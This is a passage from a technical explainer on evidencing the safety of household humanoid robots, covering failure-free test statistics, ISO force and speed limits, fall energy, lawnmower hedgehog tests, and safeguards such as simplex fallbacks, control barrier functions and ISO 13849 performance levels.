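An assessor can better justify 90% confidence if the device has a backup simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. Zhao and colleagues base their own 90% on the idea that a car's learned software has such a backup. For the tea robot, a circuit that caps motor current could be that backup for some collisions. Engineers can inspect it and test it across its whole range, and similar circuits have a long history in other machines. But 90% confidence that the cap works does not justify 90% confidence that the robot rarely hurts anyone. The assessor also needs evidence that the capped force is harmless to everyone in the home and that the cap covers most of the ways a collision can injure.

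Design evidence for the scald claim is weaker, because no simple circuit can detect whether a toddler is under the mug. An assessor would find it hard to defend even 50% for the claim on that evidence alone. The maker should present the required hours for several values of θ, as in the table, and fix the value it relies on before the results come in.

### What can make clean hours misleading

Both the 3/p rule and the Bayesian calculation assume that the trials are independent, that the device doesn't change during testing, and that test conditions resemble real use. Real test programmes break all three assumptions to some extent.

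The device changes most obviously when the maker retrains its controller. Strictly, the count of hours then starts again from zero, and no maker will leave its software alone for ten years. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a maker who fixes the cause of an accident should not strike the accident from the record and keep the earlier clean hours, because a fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit on how much the failure rate could rise. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. Zhao and colleagues partly defend assuming a constant rate, because if a simple safeguard catches most of the controller's mistakes, the overall rate may stay roughly the same as the controller evolves. They call this a first approximation, since a new controller will make different mistakes. Carrying evidence from one version to the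 next takes further assumptions.

Robots also age. A maker could collect 3.0 million hours in a year by running about 1,000 robots for 8 hours a day, but no robot would have worked for more than 2,920 hours. A customer's robot is meant to last 7,300. If a tendon in the hand tends to fray after 5,000 hours, causing the robot to drop whatever it is holding, this test would not reveal it.

To resemble real use, the test needs homes, people and tasks drawn at random from those the claim covers. Some homes will be harder for the device than others, but a random sample includes the hard cases as often as customers will meet them. If the maker chooses the homes, these differences make the result unreliable. Employees' homes, for example, may have few toddlers. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, so failure-free hours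 in childless flats are little evidence of safety around children. If one test home in ten has a child under five, the fleet needs 103 years to support the one-per-million claim for such homes.

Tuning a device on the same test used to verify it is a less visible error. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, applied the failure-free formula to software that estimates shoppers' ages and must never pass an under-18 as an adult. They needed about 60 underage samples to support an error rate below 1 in 20, about 600 for 1 in 200, and about 1,500 for 1 in 500. They then set the software's age threshold just high enough to classify every underage sample correctly. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it is, and they treat the sample sizes as a rule of thumb. A robot maker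 would make the same mistake by lowering the walking speed until the recorded near misses disappear and then counting those recordings as a clean test. It should set the speed first, then collect new hours of testing.

The calculation also depends on testers noticing and reporting harm. If a tester doesn't report a bruise, the calculation counts that hour as injury-free. Scalds serious enough for hospital treatment are probably recorded, but unreported minor injuries make level 1 claims look better supported than they are.

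Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. In a test of 100 robots in 100 homes, each robot encounters the same hallways, tables and people every day. Suppose some homes contain a feature, such as a glass table that the robot's cameras cannot see, that eventually makes it spill tea on someone. Running a robot for years in a home without that feature reveals nothing about the hazard. The test therefore provides only 100 trials for this hazard, one per home, however many hours the robots run. With no events in 100 homes, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous homes is about 3%, which could mean 300 homes among the first 10,000 customers. A maker with a fixed budget of hours therefore learns more about such hazards by moving its robots between homes than by leaving them in place.

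### When a clean record supports less confidence

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated how much a small doubt about independence can weaken the conclusions drawn from testing. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing a test would then have a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether there were ten or ten million.

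Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave only a 5% probability to clustering. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence these assessors could justify rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

The fall occurs because a very long clean run has two possible explanations. The system may fail very rarely, or the tests may be unable to produce a recorded failure, because they are all easy or because nobody detects the failures that happen. Even a very good system should fail eventually, so an extremely long clean run is unlikely under the first explanation, but under the second it is as likely as a short one. The conservative assessor therefore has to shift belief from the first explanation to the second as the run gets longer.

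*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, gives an example with 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the results support a failure probability below about 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to clustering, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

They also found that a long record with a few failures can support more confidence than an equally long record with none. If a system fails once and then succeeds many times, the first test cannot have determined the results of all the others, which rules out the extreme explanation. The failure also shows that the testers can detect one. As more tests succeed, a low failure rate becomes the best explanation for the results. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases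 the number of tests required.

This result concerns the least confidence an assessor can justify. It does not mean that a robot that has scalded someone is safer than one that has not. The model links each test only to the one before, so it cannot represent a hazard tied to a particular room or season. If the assessor's suspicion of clustering is at least as strong as the prior confidence in the goal, isolated failures do not help, and the justified confidence stays at zero. The collapse does not occur for a system that might contain no faults, because the absence of faults would explain a clean run of any length. An assessor could believe that a current limiter might be fault-free, but could not believe this of a learned controller.

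A maker should show that a device can fail the test. The maker could send a deliberately worse version of the controller through the same homes, using dummies instead of people and cold water instead of hot drinks, and check that the recorders catch the extra spills. A log that contains dropped spoons, bumped chairs and splashes on the floor is also more believable than an empty one.

### Which severities testing can cover before sale

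The limits taken from the European Commission's grid, spread over the tea robot's 7,300 hours of life, lead to very different amounts of testing.

| Level of injury | Highest rate | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 robots | Robots needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first aid) | 1 in 14,600 hours | 44,000 | 55 days | 15 |
| 2 (possible hospital visit) | 1 in 7.3 million hours | 22 million | 75 years | 7,500 |
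| 3 (lasting more than six months) | 1 in 73 million hours | 219 million | 750 years | 75,000 |
| 4 (possible death) | 1 in 730 million hours | 2.2 billion | 7,500 years | 750,000 |

A maker can test level 1 claims directly before sale, even if the fleet causes some minor injuries during testing. If it caused ten, the results could still support the claim after about 250,000 hours of testing, or ten months.

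Almost no maker could test level 2 collisions directly. At NEO's price of $20,000, the 7,500 robots needed would cost $150 million, not including pay for people to watch them. Prior knowledge reduces the testing needed, but even if the maker were already 90% confident that the robot meets a goal ten times stricter than the claim, the fleet would still need about 21 years. For levels 3 and 4, no realistic combination of fleet and prior knowledge is enough. The 75,000 robots needed for level 3 are about twice the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026.

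Level 2 scalds are a partial exception because their claim is stated per delivery. A robot in a home might carry one hot drink an hour, but testers could perhaps run 20. At that pace, 100 robots would complete the required 22 million deliveries in 3.7 years, and 400 robots would do so in less than a year. Butler and Finelli noted this advantage for systems that act only occasionally, but warned that each action usually takes longer to test and that someone has to judge each result. Testers also cannot let the robot carry hot tea past real toddlers, so they would have to use lukewarm water and volunteers or dummies, and count the splashes that would have scalded. The result then depends on how well the staged deliveries match real ones.

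Testers can also shorten the test by measuring a more frequent event that comes before the injury. Suppose one in 100 spills onto a person causes a level 2 scald. The robot would then meet its claim if it spilled on people less than once in 73,000 deliveries, and testers could show that with the fleet in two weeks. The saving depends on the one-in-100 figure, which needs its own evidence and is probably higher for toddlers than for adults.

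Makers can multiply the rate at which the controller makes a dangerous movement by the rate at which a safeguard misses it only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example of three separately written programs that vote on each output. Suppose that each fails once in 10,000 hours, and that at least two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would calculate about one in 33 million hours, when the actual rate is more than 300 times higher. Experiments with separately written programs have found many more joint failures than would occur if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail. In a home, the low sun that hides a toddler from the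 learned controller may also hide the toddler from a camera-based safeguard.

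## Limiting and measuring what the hardware can do to a body

Testing cannot show that severe injuries are rare enough, so the strongest evidence of safety a maker can have before sale is a physical limit on the device's force, speed, mass or temperature. A motor that is too weak to break a finger will not do so in any home, whatever the controller commands. Engineers can check the motor, gears and arm on a bench in days, and the result still holds after the controller is retrained.

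The bound has to come from the hardware, though. NEO's motors can drive it much faster than a walk, so any lower speed limit depends on electronics or software. The bound must also be low enough to avoid injuring whoever the robot hits.

### From pain to a speed limit

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots working beside people in factories. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how it turns pain measurements into limits on a robot's movement. ISO has since copied the contact limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, part of its industrial robot standard. Revising that standard took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

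The calculation treats the robot as one mass, the body part as another, and the tissue between them as a spring. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment, so it doesn't matter whether they bounce apart afterwards. The energy in the spring is then ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ combines the robot's mass m_R and the body part's mass m_H:

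μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below its limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The force limits, stiffnesses and body masses in the table come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The specification at least doubles the force limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except for the head, where it gives no higher limit. The last two columns apply the formula to a hard robot hand with an assumed effective mass of 2 kg, and to the whole robot moving as one rigid 30 kg body.

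| Body region | Sustained force limit | Brief impact limit | Top speed, 2 kg hand | Top speed, 30 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given | 0.20 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None given | 0.29 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 1.28 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 1.59 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.51 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
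| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 1.41 m/s | 0.43 m/s |

At its walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the tea robot carries about 29 J of kinetic energy. If it were rigid and walked into an adult's chest, about 17 J would go into compressing the chest, and the force would peak at about 920 N, more than three times the limit. A chest compressed with the maximum allowed force absorbs only 1.6 J. A real robot bends at its joints and has a soft covering, so the true force is lower, but only a measurement can show whether it is below the limit.

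The formula also assumes that the person can recoil, which is not true of someone standing against a wall. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's constraints do not explicitly cover this case, and they recommend treating the trapped body part as infinitely heavy. For a hand caught between the robot's 2 kg hand and a table edge, that lowers the speed limit from 1.51 to 0.72 m/s.

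### What a gentler robot gives up

Reducing the robot's mass helps most when the robot hits a heavy part of the body. Going from 30 kg to 2 kg triples the permitted speed against a chest but raises it by only 13% against a hand, because a hand is so light that a robot of either mass pushes it away. A lighter robot also has less room for batteries and strong motors, and if it has legs, it is easier to knock over.

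*Compliant drives* give way when someone pushes them. Much of a robot arm's apparent mass comes from the spinning parts of its motors, and their effect grows with the square of the gear ratio. A motor behind 100:1 gears feels a hundred times heavier than the same motor behind 10:1 gears. The low ratios in NEO's hands reduce this apparent mass, but a motor with little gearing has to be larger for the same strength, and it heats up when it holds a load still.

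Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that imitates physical compliance by making a robot arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulation, it allowed two robot arms to move faster within the ISO limits. But the controller works only while the sensors, software and motors respond correctly and in time, so a maker that relies on it instead of a physical limit has another mechanism to test.

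Padding spreads a blow over time and area. To keep the 30 kg robot within the chest limit at walking speed, the padding would have to absorb about 15 J. If it behaved like a simple spring, it would have to compress by about 11 cm, which is more than most people would accept on a robot that has to fit through doorways. Better materials, flexible joints and a slower walk would all reduce the thickness needed. Slowing to 0.7 m/s cuts the energy to a quarter. Thick padding also traps heat, and fingers that have to grip a cup handle have very little room for it.

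Torque limits reduce a robot's usefulness more directly than other limits do. NEO can carry 25 kg, which weighs 245 N. If its two arms share the load equally, each must lift with about 123 N, and can probably press a person against a wall with about the same force. That exceeds the sustained limits for the face and abdomen. A robot that carried nothing heavier than a full mug would need only about 5 N beyond the force required to hold up its own arm, but few people would pay $20,000 for it. The maker could set a lower cap for most chores and a higher one for heavy loads, but the robot would then need a reliable way to select the right cap for each task.

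Covered joints cost less, though the covers restrict movement, make repairs slower and eventually tear. Inspectors can check them with a finger-sized probe.

### Measuring a contact

Testers measure these forces by driving the robot into an instrument that stands in for the body. A typical instrument has a spring about as stiff as the chosen body region, with a rubber layer in front that imitates soft tissue. A sensor records the force over time, and a pressure-sensitive film shows where the force concentrates.

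ISO (2023) standardised the methods in ISO/PAS 5672. The final draft has separate procedures for impacts and for pinching and crushing. For an impact, testers can use an instrument with a moving part, or a fixed one whose readings they convert. The document covers professional robots in industry and services but excludes consumer robots, although ISO notes that testers may apply the methods to them where appropriate. A household robot's maker can therefore use the same instruments but has to justify its own limits.

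The result depends on where and how the robot hits. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), researchers fitted a robot arm with pressure-sensitive pads and chose a speed at which the calculated collision force exceeded the 280 N limit in some arm positions but not in others. They tested nine collisions for every sensitivity setting, in three directions on each of three parts of the arm. A humanoid needs many more tests because its two arms, knees and head can all hit someone.

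Calculation can help testers find the worst positions, but the usual simplified formula is unreliable. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too conservative, yet in certain robot positions missed local effects that could endanger people.

During these tests, testers should command the highest speed and force the hardware allows. If they let the learned controller choose the movements, they measure only how the controller usually behaves, and the result may change with the next software update.

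The permitted speed also depends on what the robot is holding. For a given pressure limit, doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed, according to Zanella and colleagues. By the same rule, the corner of a tray with a contact area of 0.1 cm² would reduce it to a tenth of the speed permitted at 1 cm². The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 requires an assessment of the robot together with its tool and task, and no longer treats any robot as collaborative in itself. This assessment works in a factory, where an arm may hold the same gripper for years, but a household robot changes its tool whenever it picks something up.

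### Whose pain the limits describe

Many of the limits are based on a University of Mainz project in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* notes that the specification uses the third quartile of such data. About three quarters of the volunteers therefore felt pain at or below the limit.

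This is still fairly reassuring for healthy adults. In that later study, pain began below the ISO limits, but people reached the most pain they could bear at levels above those limits, and even then very few had minor bruises. A contact within the limits would rarely cause a level 1 injury in healthy adults, let alone the level 2 injuries in the tea robot's collision claim.

Other studies show how much measured pain thresholds depend on the test. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, used impacts instead of slow pressing and tested 15 places on the body, but all 90 of their volunteers were Korean men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes an impact trial with 37 people, two contact surfaces and two places on the body. Its results differed considerably from those of earlier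 studies, and its authors attribute this to different contact conditions.

None of these groups resembles a household with a toddler and a grandparent. Researchers cannot ethically press on a two-year-old until it hurts, and the test itself could injure a volunteer with brittle bones. The missing data matters most for the head, because a robot's hand at the height of an adult's hip is level with a toddler's face. A risk assessment based on adult bodies may treat the face as an unlikely place to hit.

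Using a child's weight in the formula gives a less protective speed limit. With a 12 kg toddler in place of the adult and the same chest limit and stiffness, the permitted speed of the 30 kg robot rises from 0.43 to 0.60 m/s, because a lighter body moves away more easily. But the toddler moves away by falling over. At walking speed, the robot would push the child backwards at a metre per second or more, and the worst injury might come from hitting the floor or the corner of a table. An older person may also fall and break a hip after a push that did not hurt. Pain data do not provide a limit on how hard the robot can shove someone, so the maker needs to set one separately.

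ISO 13482:2014, the standard for personal care robots, is closer to the tea robot's setting. It covers mobile servant robots for users of any age or ability and, where appropriate, considers pets. However, ISO (2014) warns in its summary that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed at the time. ISO lists the standard as due for revision. The standard excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and NEO can run at 22 km/h, so its maker would have to limit its speed before using the standard.

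Car-safety research could fill part of the gap. Crash laboratories have dummies that match the size and weight of children at various ages, and Zanella and colleagues report that early robot-safety work borrowed injury thresholds from car crashes. These thresholds mark lasting damage, so they suit claims about level 3 and 4 injuries. A robot could stay well below them and still bruise a child. For children and frail people, a cautious maker would probably set its limits well below the adult pain values and admit that the safety margin is a judgement.

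### When the robot falls

A two-legged robot stores energy by standing. If the tea robot's centre of mass is 0.85 m above the floor, a fall releases up to 30 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 250 J, more than eight times its kinetic energy when walking. This energy comes from gravity rather than the motors, so limiting motor torque does not reduce it.

As a rough model, suppose the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.7 m tall. When its head has fallen to 0.85 m, about the height of a two-year-old, it is moving at 5 m/s and strikes like a 10 kg mass. That is about 26 times the speed at which such a mass would reach the limit for an adult's forehead. Bending joints and padding would soften the blow, but they would have to absorb nearly all of it to meet that limit.

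An emergency stop is harder to design for a robot that has to balance. Cutting the power to a factory arm is usually safe because brakes hold it still, but a balancing robot can fall unless it kneels or sits first. That requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If the balance software has failed, neither cutting the power immediately nor trying to lower the robot first is safe. The robot could also fall on the person pressing the button, who is likely to be standing nearby.

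A wide wheeled base would keep the robot upright without power, but the robot couldn't climb stairs and perhaps couldn't cross high thresholds. A legged robot could crouch while carrying tea. With its centre of mass at 0.4 m, a fall would release up to about 118 J, less than half as much as a fall from upright, but the robot would walk more slowly and use more energy. Either change limits harm more reliably than a low measured rate of falls, because it works even when the balance software fails.

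Standards for balancing robots are still at an early stage. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for new designs but requires agreed tests of the outcomes.

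In 2025, a study group at the engineering association IEEE recommended developing a common classification of humanoid robots, ways to measure and test their stability, and guidance on how they should interact with people. A useful stability test for a household robot would record whether a push makes it fall, where it lands and how hard it hits. The ISO standard will not cover homes, so the maker of a household humanoid can only adapt it.

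### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, depends partly on impact measurements. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

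Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports Gruendel's claim that he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot and measured blows twenty times above the threshold of pain. He estimated that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door, and that an engineer removed a safety feature because of how it looked. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the complaint alleges the company had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses.

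Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The allegations are not evidence that Figure's robots are dangerous, and Figure 02 is an older model that worked in a factory. Neither Landymore nor DDG gives the measured force in newtons or the body region behind the pain threshold, so outsiders cannot compare the reported values with the ISO limits. Figure could resolve much of the technical dispute by having an outside laboratory measure its current robot's worst-case impacts and publishing the forces, positions and speeds.

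### How laboratories test robotic lawnmowers

Robotic lawnmowers have more mature hardware tests, set out in the international standard IEC 60335-2-107. Testers push a rigid, foot-shaped probe against the edge of the housing and check that the blade cannot touch the probe. They also lift and tilt the mower and check that the blade stops within about two seconds. These tests do not depend on how the mower recognises people or plans its route, so a laboratory can repeat them on any model and get a clear pass or fail.

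A probe represents only the bodies its designers considered. A mower that keeps its blade away from an adult's shoe may still reach a crawling child's fingers or a small animal, and a blade that takes two seconds to stop can injure a hand already under the housing.

Hedgehogs exposed this weakness. They are active at night, when some owners run their mowers, and they often curl up instead of fleeing. In tests published in 2021, the Danish biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 robotic mower models into dead hedgehogs. Some models caused severe damage, while others consistently caused none. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected the youngest hedgehogs, which weighed under 200 g, even on contact.

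No mower model detected the animals at a distance, so the ones that did not injure them must have avoided it because of how they were built or how they responded to touch. A maker can therefore protect an animal that the mower's software does not recognise.

The researchers later tested 19 models, and in all but one case the mower again had to touch the carcass to detect it. Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be damaged, and height mattered more than other measures of size. The team used these results to design a standard hedgehog test that laboratories could apply to any mower. The results show which mowers can hurt a hedgehog on contact, but they give little indication of how often living hedgehogs get hurt in gardens, because carcasses do not move.

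For the tea robot, an equivalent set of probes might include models of a toddler's fingers, a cat's tail and an older person's forearm. There is no agreed set for household humanoids, so the maker would have to build the probes, explain why it chose them, and add new ones when an injury reveals a body part or posture it had missed.

### Where the harm needs little force

Force limits work when the robot's own movement supplies the energy that injures someone. In many household hazards, the energy comes from another source, or very little is enough to injure someone.

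NEO's fingers press with up to 45 N, which is below every force limit in the table above, but a sharp kitchen knife can cut skin with a few newtons. A torque limit low enough to make a knife safe in that hand would leave the hand too weak to be useful. The maker can exclude knives from the operating conditions, but then the robot has to recognise every knife, including one under a dishcloth. Locking knives away is more reliable, but only if the owner does it.

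Hot liquid can spill and burn someone without any force from the robot, so the useful physical limits are on the drink and its container. A self-closing lid doesn't depend on anyone remembering to close it, and a dispenser that mixes in cold water can limit the drink's temperature before the robot picks up the mug. These measures still work after a controller error, but they fail if the owner uses another mug.

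A robot needs less force to turn a stove knob than to open many doors, and a tea towel left on the lit burner can start a fire after the robot has left the kitchen. A lock or automatic shut-off on the stove limits this hazard better than any change to the robot's arm.

The robot's battery can also start a fire, and the collision tests do almost nothing to address that hazard. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) warns that large battery packs in home robots can catch fire and release toxic gas, as happened with some electric scooters and bicycles. It says some standards treat 1 kWh as the threshold for a large battery, and a humanoid's pack may exceed that many times over. Exponent sells battery tests, so it has a financial interest in the warning, but the hazard is well established. Makers can address it by putting barriers between cells and by deliberately overheating one cell in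 tests to see whether the fire spreads.

A robot can also endanger people while standing still. If a 30 kg robot stops in a narrow hallway during a fire, a frail person may be unable to get past it. The robot is harder to move if its joints lock when the power fails, and it may fall across the doorway if they go limp. A maker can test this by switching the robot off in the narrowest hallway its claim allows and asking older volunteers to get past.

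## Testing the safeguards that work independently of the learned controller

A safeguard that responds to the situation can be stricter than a fixed cap on motor force. It can limit the robot to a very low speed near a toddler and allow a normal walking speed in an empty hallway. But it needs a sensor, software and a way to act on the motors, and each of these can fail.

Testers can replace the learned controller, which may send a dangerous command only once in a thousand hours, with a program that sends the safeguard one every ten seconds. If the tea robot's speed limiter blocks 300,000 such commands in a row, testers can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that its chance of missing one is at most 1 in 100,000. Ten robots could finish that test in four days. The conditions have to vary as they would in use, with full and empty batteries, cold and hot motors, and light and heavy loads.

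### Switching to a trusted fallback

In the *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a simple controller that engineers have verified can take over from a complex one. The complex, learned controller normally drives the robot. A monitor tracks the robot's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to prevent harm.

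Engineers can calculate the latest safe moment in advance. A robot walking towards a person at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d_stop = v × t + v² / 2a

A device moving at 1.4 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², stops in 0.63 m. The monitor uses only the distance and the speed. Because the formula doesn't include the learned controller, the result still holds after retraining.

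The architecture works only if the learned controller cannot bypass the monitor and command the motors directly, which Tsai and colleagues assume for all such mechanisms. A maker can meet this condition by running the monitor on a separate processor that every motor command must pass through. Testers can then crash the main computer, flood the connection with messages and send commands in the wrong format, checking each time that the fallback takes over.

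The fallback also has to suit the situation. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the accident in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian to perception software that misclassified the scene, so the car made a normally cautious move when it should have stayed still. A household robot has the same problem if it misperceives the room when choosing whether to stop, kneel or put down a mug.

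### Slowing down before the limit

A simplex switch leaves the learned controller in full command until the last safe moment. A *control barrier function* restricts it gradually. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. As Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, a command u keeps the robot safe if it satisfies

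∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here f and g describe how the robot moves, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The rule therefore allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from falling at the boundary, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. A filter applies the rule by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed.

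Suppose the robot approaches a person along a straight line and must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. If the person stands still and the robot moves at speed v, h falls at rate v. Choosing α(h) = h, with a coefficient of one per second, turns the inequality into v ≤ d − 0.5. If the person also walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − w.

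| Distance | Speed limit, person standing still | Speed limit, person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.9 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | Back away at 0.3 m/s |

When a walking robot is 2.5 m from a person, the filter does not change its commands. At 0.7 m, with the person approaching, the robot has to retreat. If there is a wall behind it, no available command satisfies the inequality and the guarantee no longer applies.

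The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Under this rule, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s starts to brake at 1.4 m/s², which tilts the surface of a drink by about 8 degrees before the liquid sloshes. Halving α halves the braking and reduces the tilt to about 4 degrees, but the robot must then start braking 3.3 m from the person instead of 1.9 m. In a small flat, it would rarely reach walking speed.

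### Looking further ahead

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from a collision to identify every state in which the robot's best response could not prevent it if the person moved in the worst possible way. The robot in the stopping example takes 0.8 seconds to stop. A toddler running at 1 m/s covers another 0.8 m in that time, so the robot must begin braking 1.43 m away. If the analysis allows for a child running at 2 m/s, the distance grows to 2.23 m. If engineers set no limits on how people may move, the robot will hardly be able to pass a doorway.

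The calculation also becomes unmanageable for complicated robots. With 50 grid points for each variable, one distance and one speed give 2,500 states to check. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, which give about 6 × 10²³ states. Approximations reduce the work, but engineers still usually apply the method to a simplified model and must then show that the real robot's behavior stays close to the model's.

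A *predictive safety filter* checks only the near future. Before each movement, it simulates the proposed command followed by a backup plan that brings the robot to a safe stop. If the simulation stays within the limits, the robot carries out the command and stores the new backup. If not, it follows the backup it stored a moment earlier. The robot therefore always has a plan that was safe according to its model, but that plan may fail if the model omits something relevant, such as a wet floor or the weight of a full kettle.

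### Stopping without spilling

The experiment on braking and spilled water that Tsai and colleagues cite comes from *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). A fixed Franka robot arm was carrying an open cylinder, 80 mm wide and filled with water to a height of 100 mm, at about 0.5 m/s when the emergency stop began.

The researchers' controller treats the water as a pendulum swinging inside the container, and it can tilt the container to follow the water. Twenty times a second, it plans the fastest stop that keeps the water's surface within 5 degrees of level relative to the container, so a stopping plan is ready before anyone needs it. For comparison, the researchers used a controller that penalised sudden changes in acceleration just as much but ignored the water. They also tested their own controller with wrong pendulum lengths.

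| Controller | Stopping time | Largest tilt of the water |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the water | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct pendulum length | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

Avoiding a spill took another 0.14 seconds, or an extra 3 to 4 cm of travel if the arm slowed evenly. The extra distance matters little unless the arm is very close to a person, such as 3 cm from a child's face.

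The controller with the overlong pendulum tilted the water by 5.5 degrees in simulation but 8.1 degrees in the real test, so a maker that tested the stop only in simulation would have underestimated the tilt. Hynninen and Kyrki also used a plain cylinder and assumed that the water was level when the stop began, that the arm could move in any direction, and that every direction was equally hazardous. A coffee mug has a more complicated shape, and a kitchen robot that stops to avoid a person should not swing hot tea towards them.

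The tilt of 22.3 degrees raised the water by 16.4 mm at the container's wall. A mug filled to 2 cm below the rim might have contained the water, although splashes can rise higher than the surface. For the tea robot, underfilling the mug and closing the lid may prevent more spills than a better model of the liquid would, and both are easier to verify.

A gentler stop protects both the person in the way and anyone near the drink only if it begins earlier. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing this with water and a padded moving obstacle. Testers would vary the load, floor grip, clearance and timing to find out when the robot can still stop safely, then check whether it starts to stop soon enough.

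### What a performance level promises

All these methods need working hardware. ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, rates safety functions from *performance level* a to e according to how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. Level d allows an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours.

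Engineers calculate this rating from component data rather than by running a machine for millions of hours. One such figure is the number of operations after which 10% of a relay's units have failed dangerously. If that number is 2 million and the relay switches 29,200 times a year, its mean time to dangerous failure is 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 29,200), or about 685 years. The standard normally caps this mean at 100 years for each channel, which is one complete path from sensor to motor cut-off. A mean of 100 years corresponds to 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, slightly more than level d allows.

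A single good channel is therefore not enough to reach level d. Engineers can add a second channel, so that no single fault disables the function, or a self-test that stops the robot when it finds a fault. They also have to estimate what share of dangerous faults the self-tests detect, and show that a single cause, such as heat or a faulty power supply, is unlikely to disable both channels.

A safety function works only if every stage works, so the stages' failure rates add up. If a bumper fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, the logic 0.1 times and the motor cut-off 0.2 times, the whole function fails dangerously 0.6 times per million hours, which is within level d.

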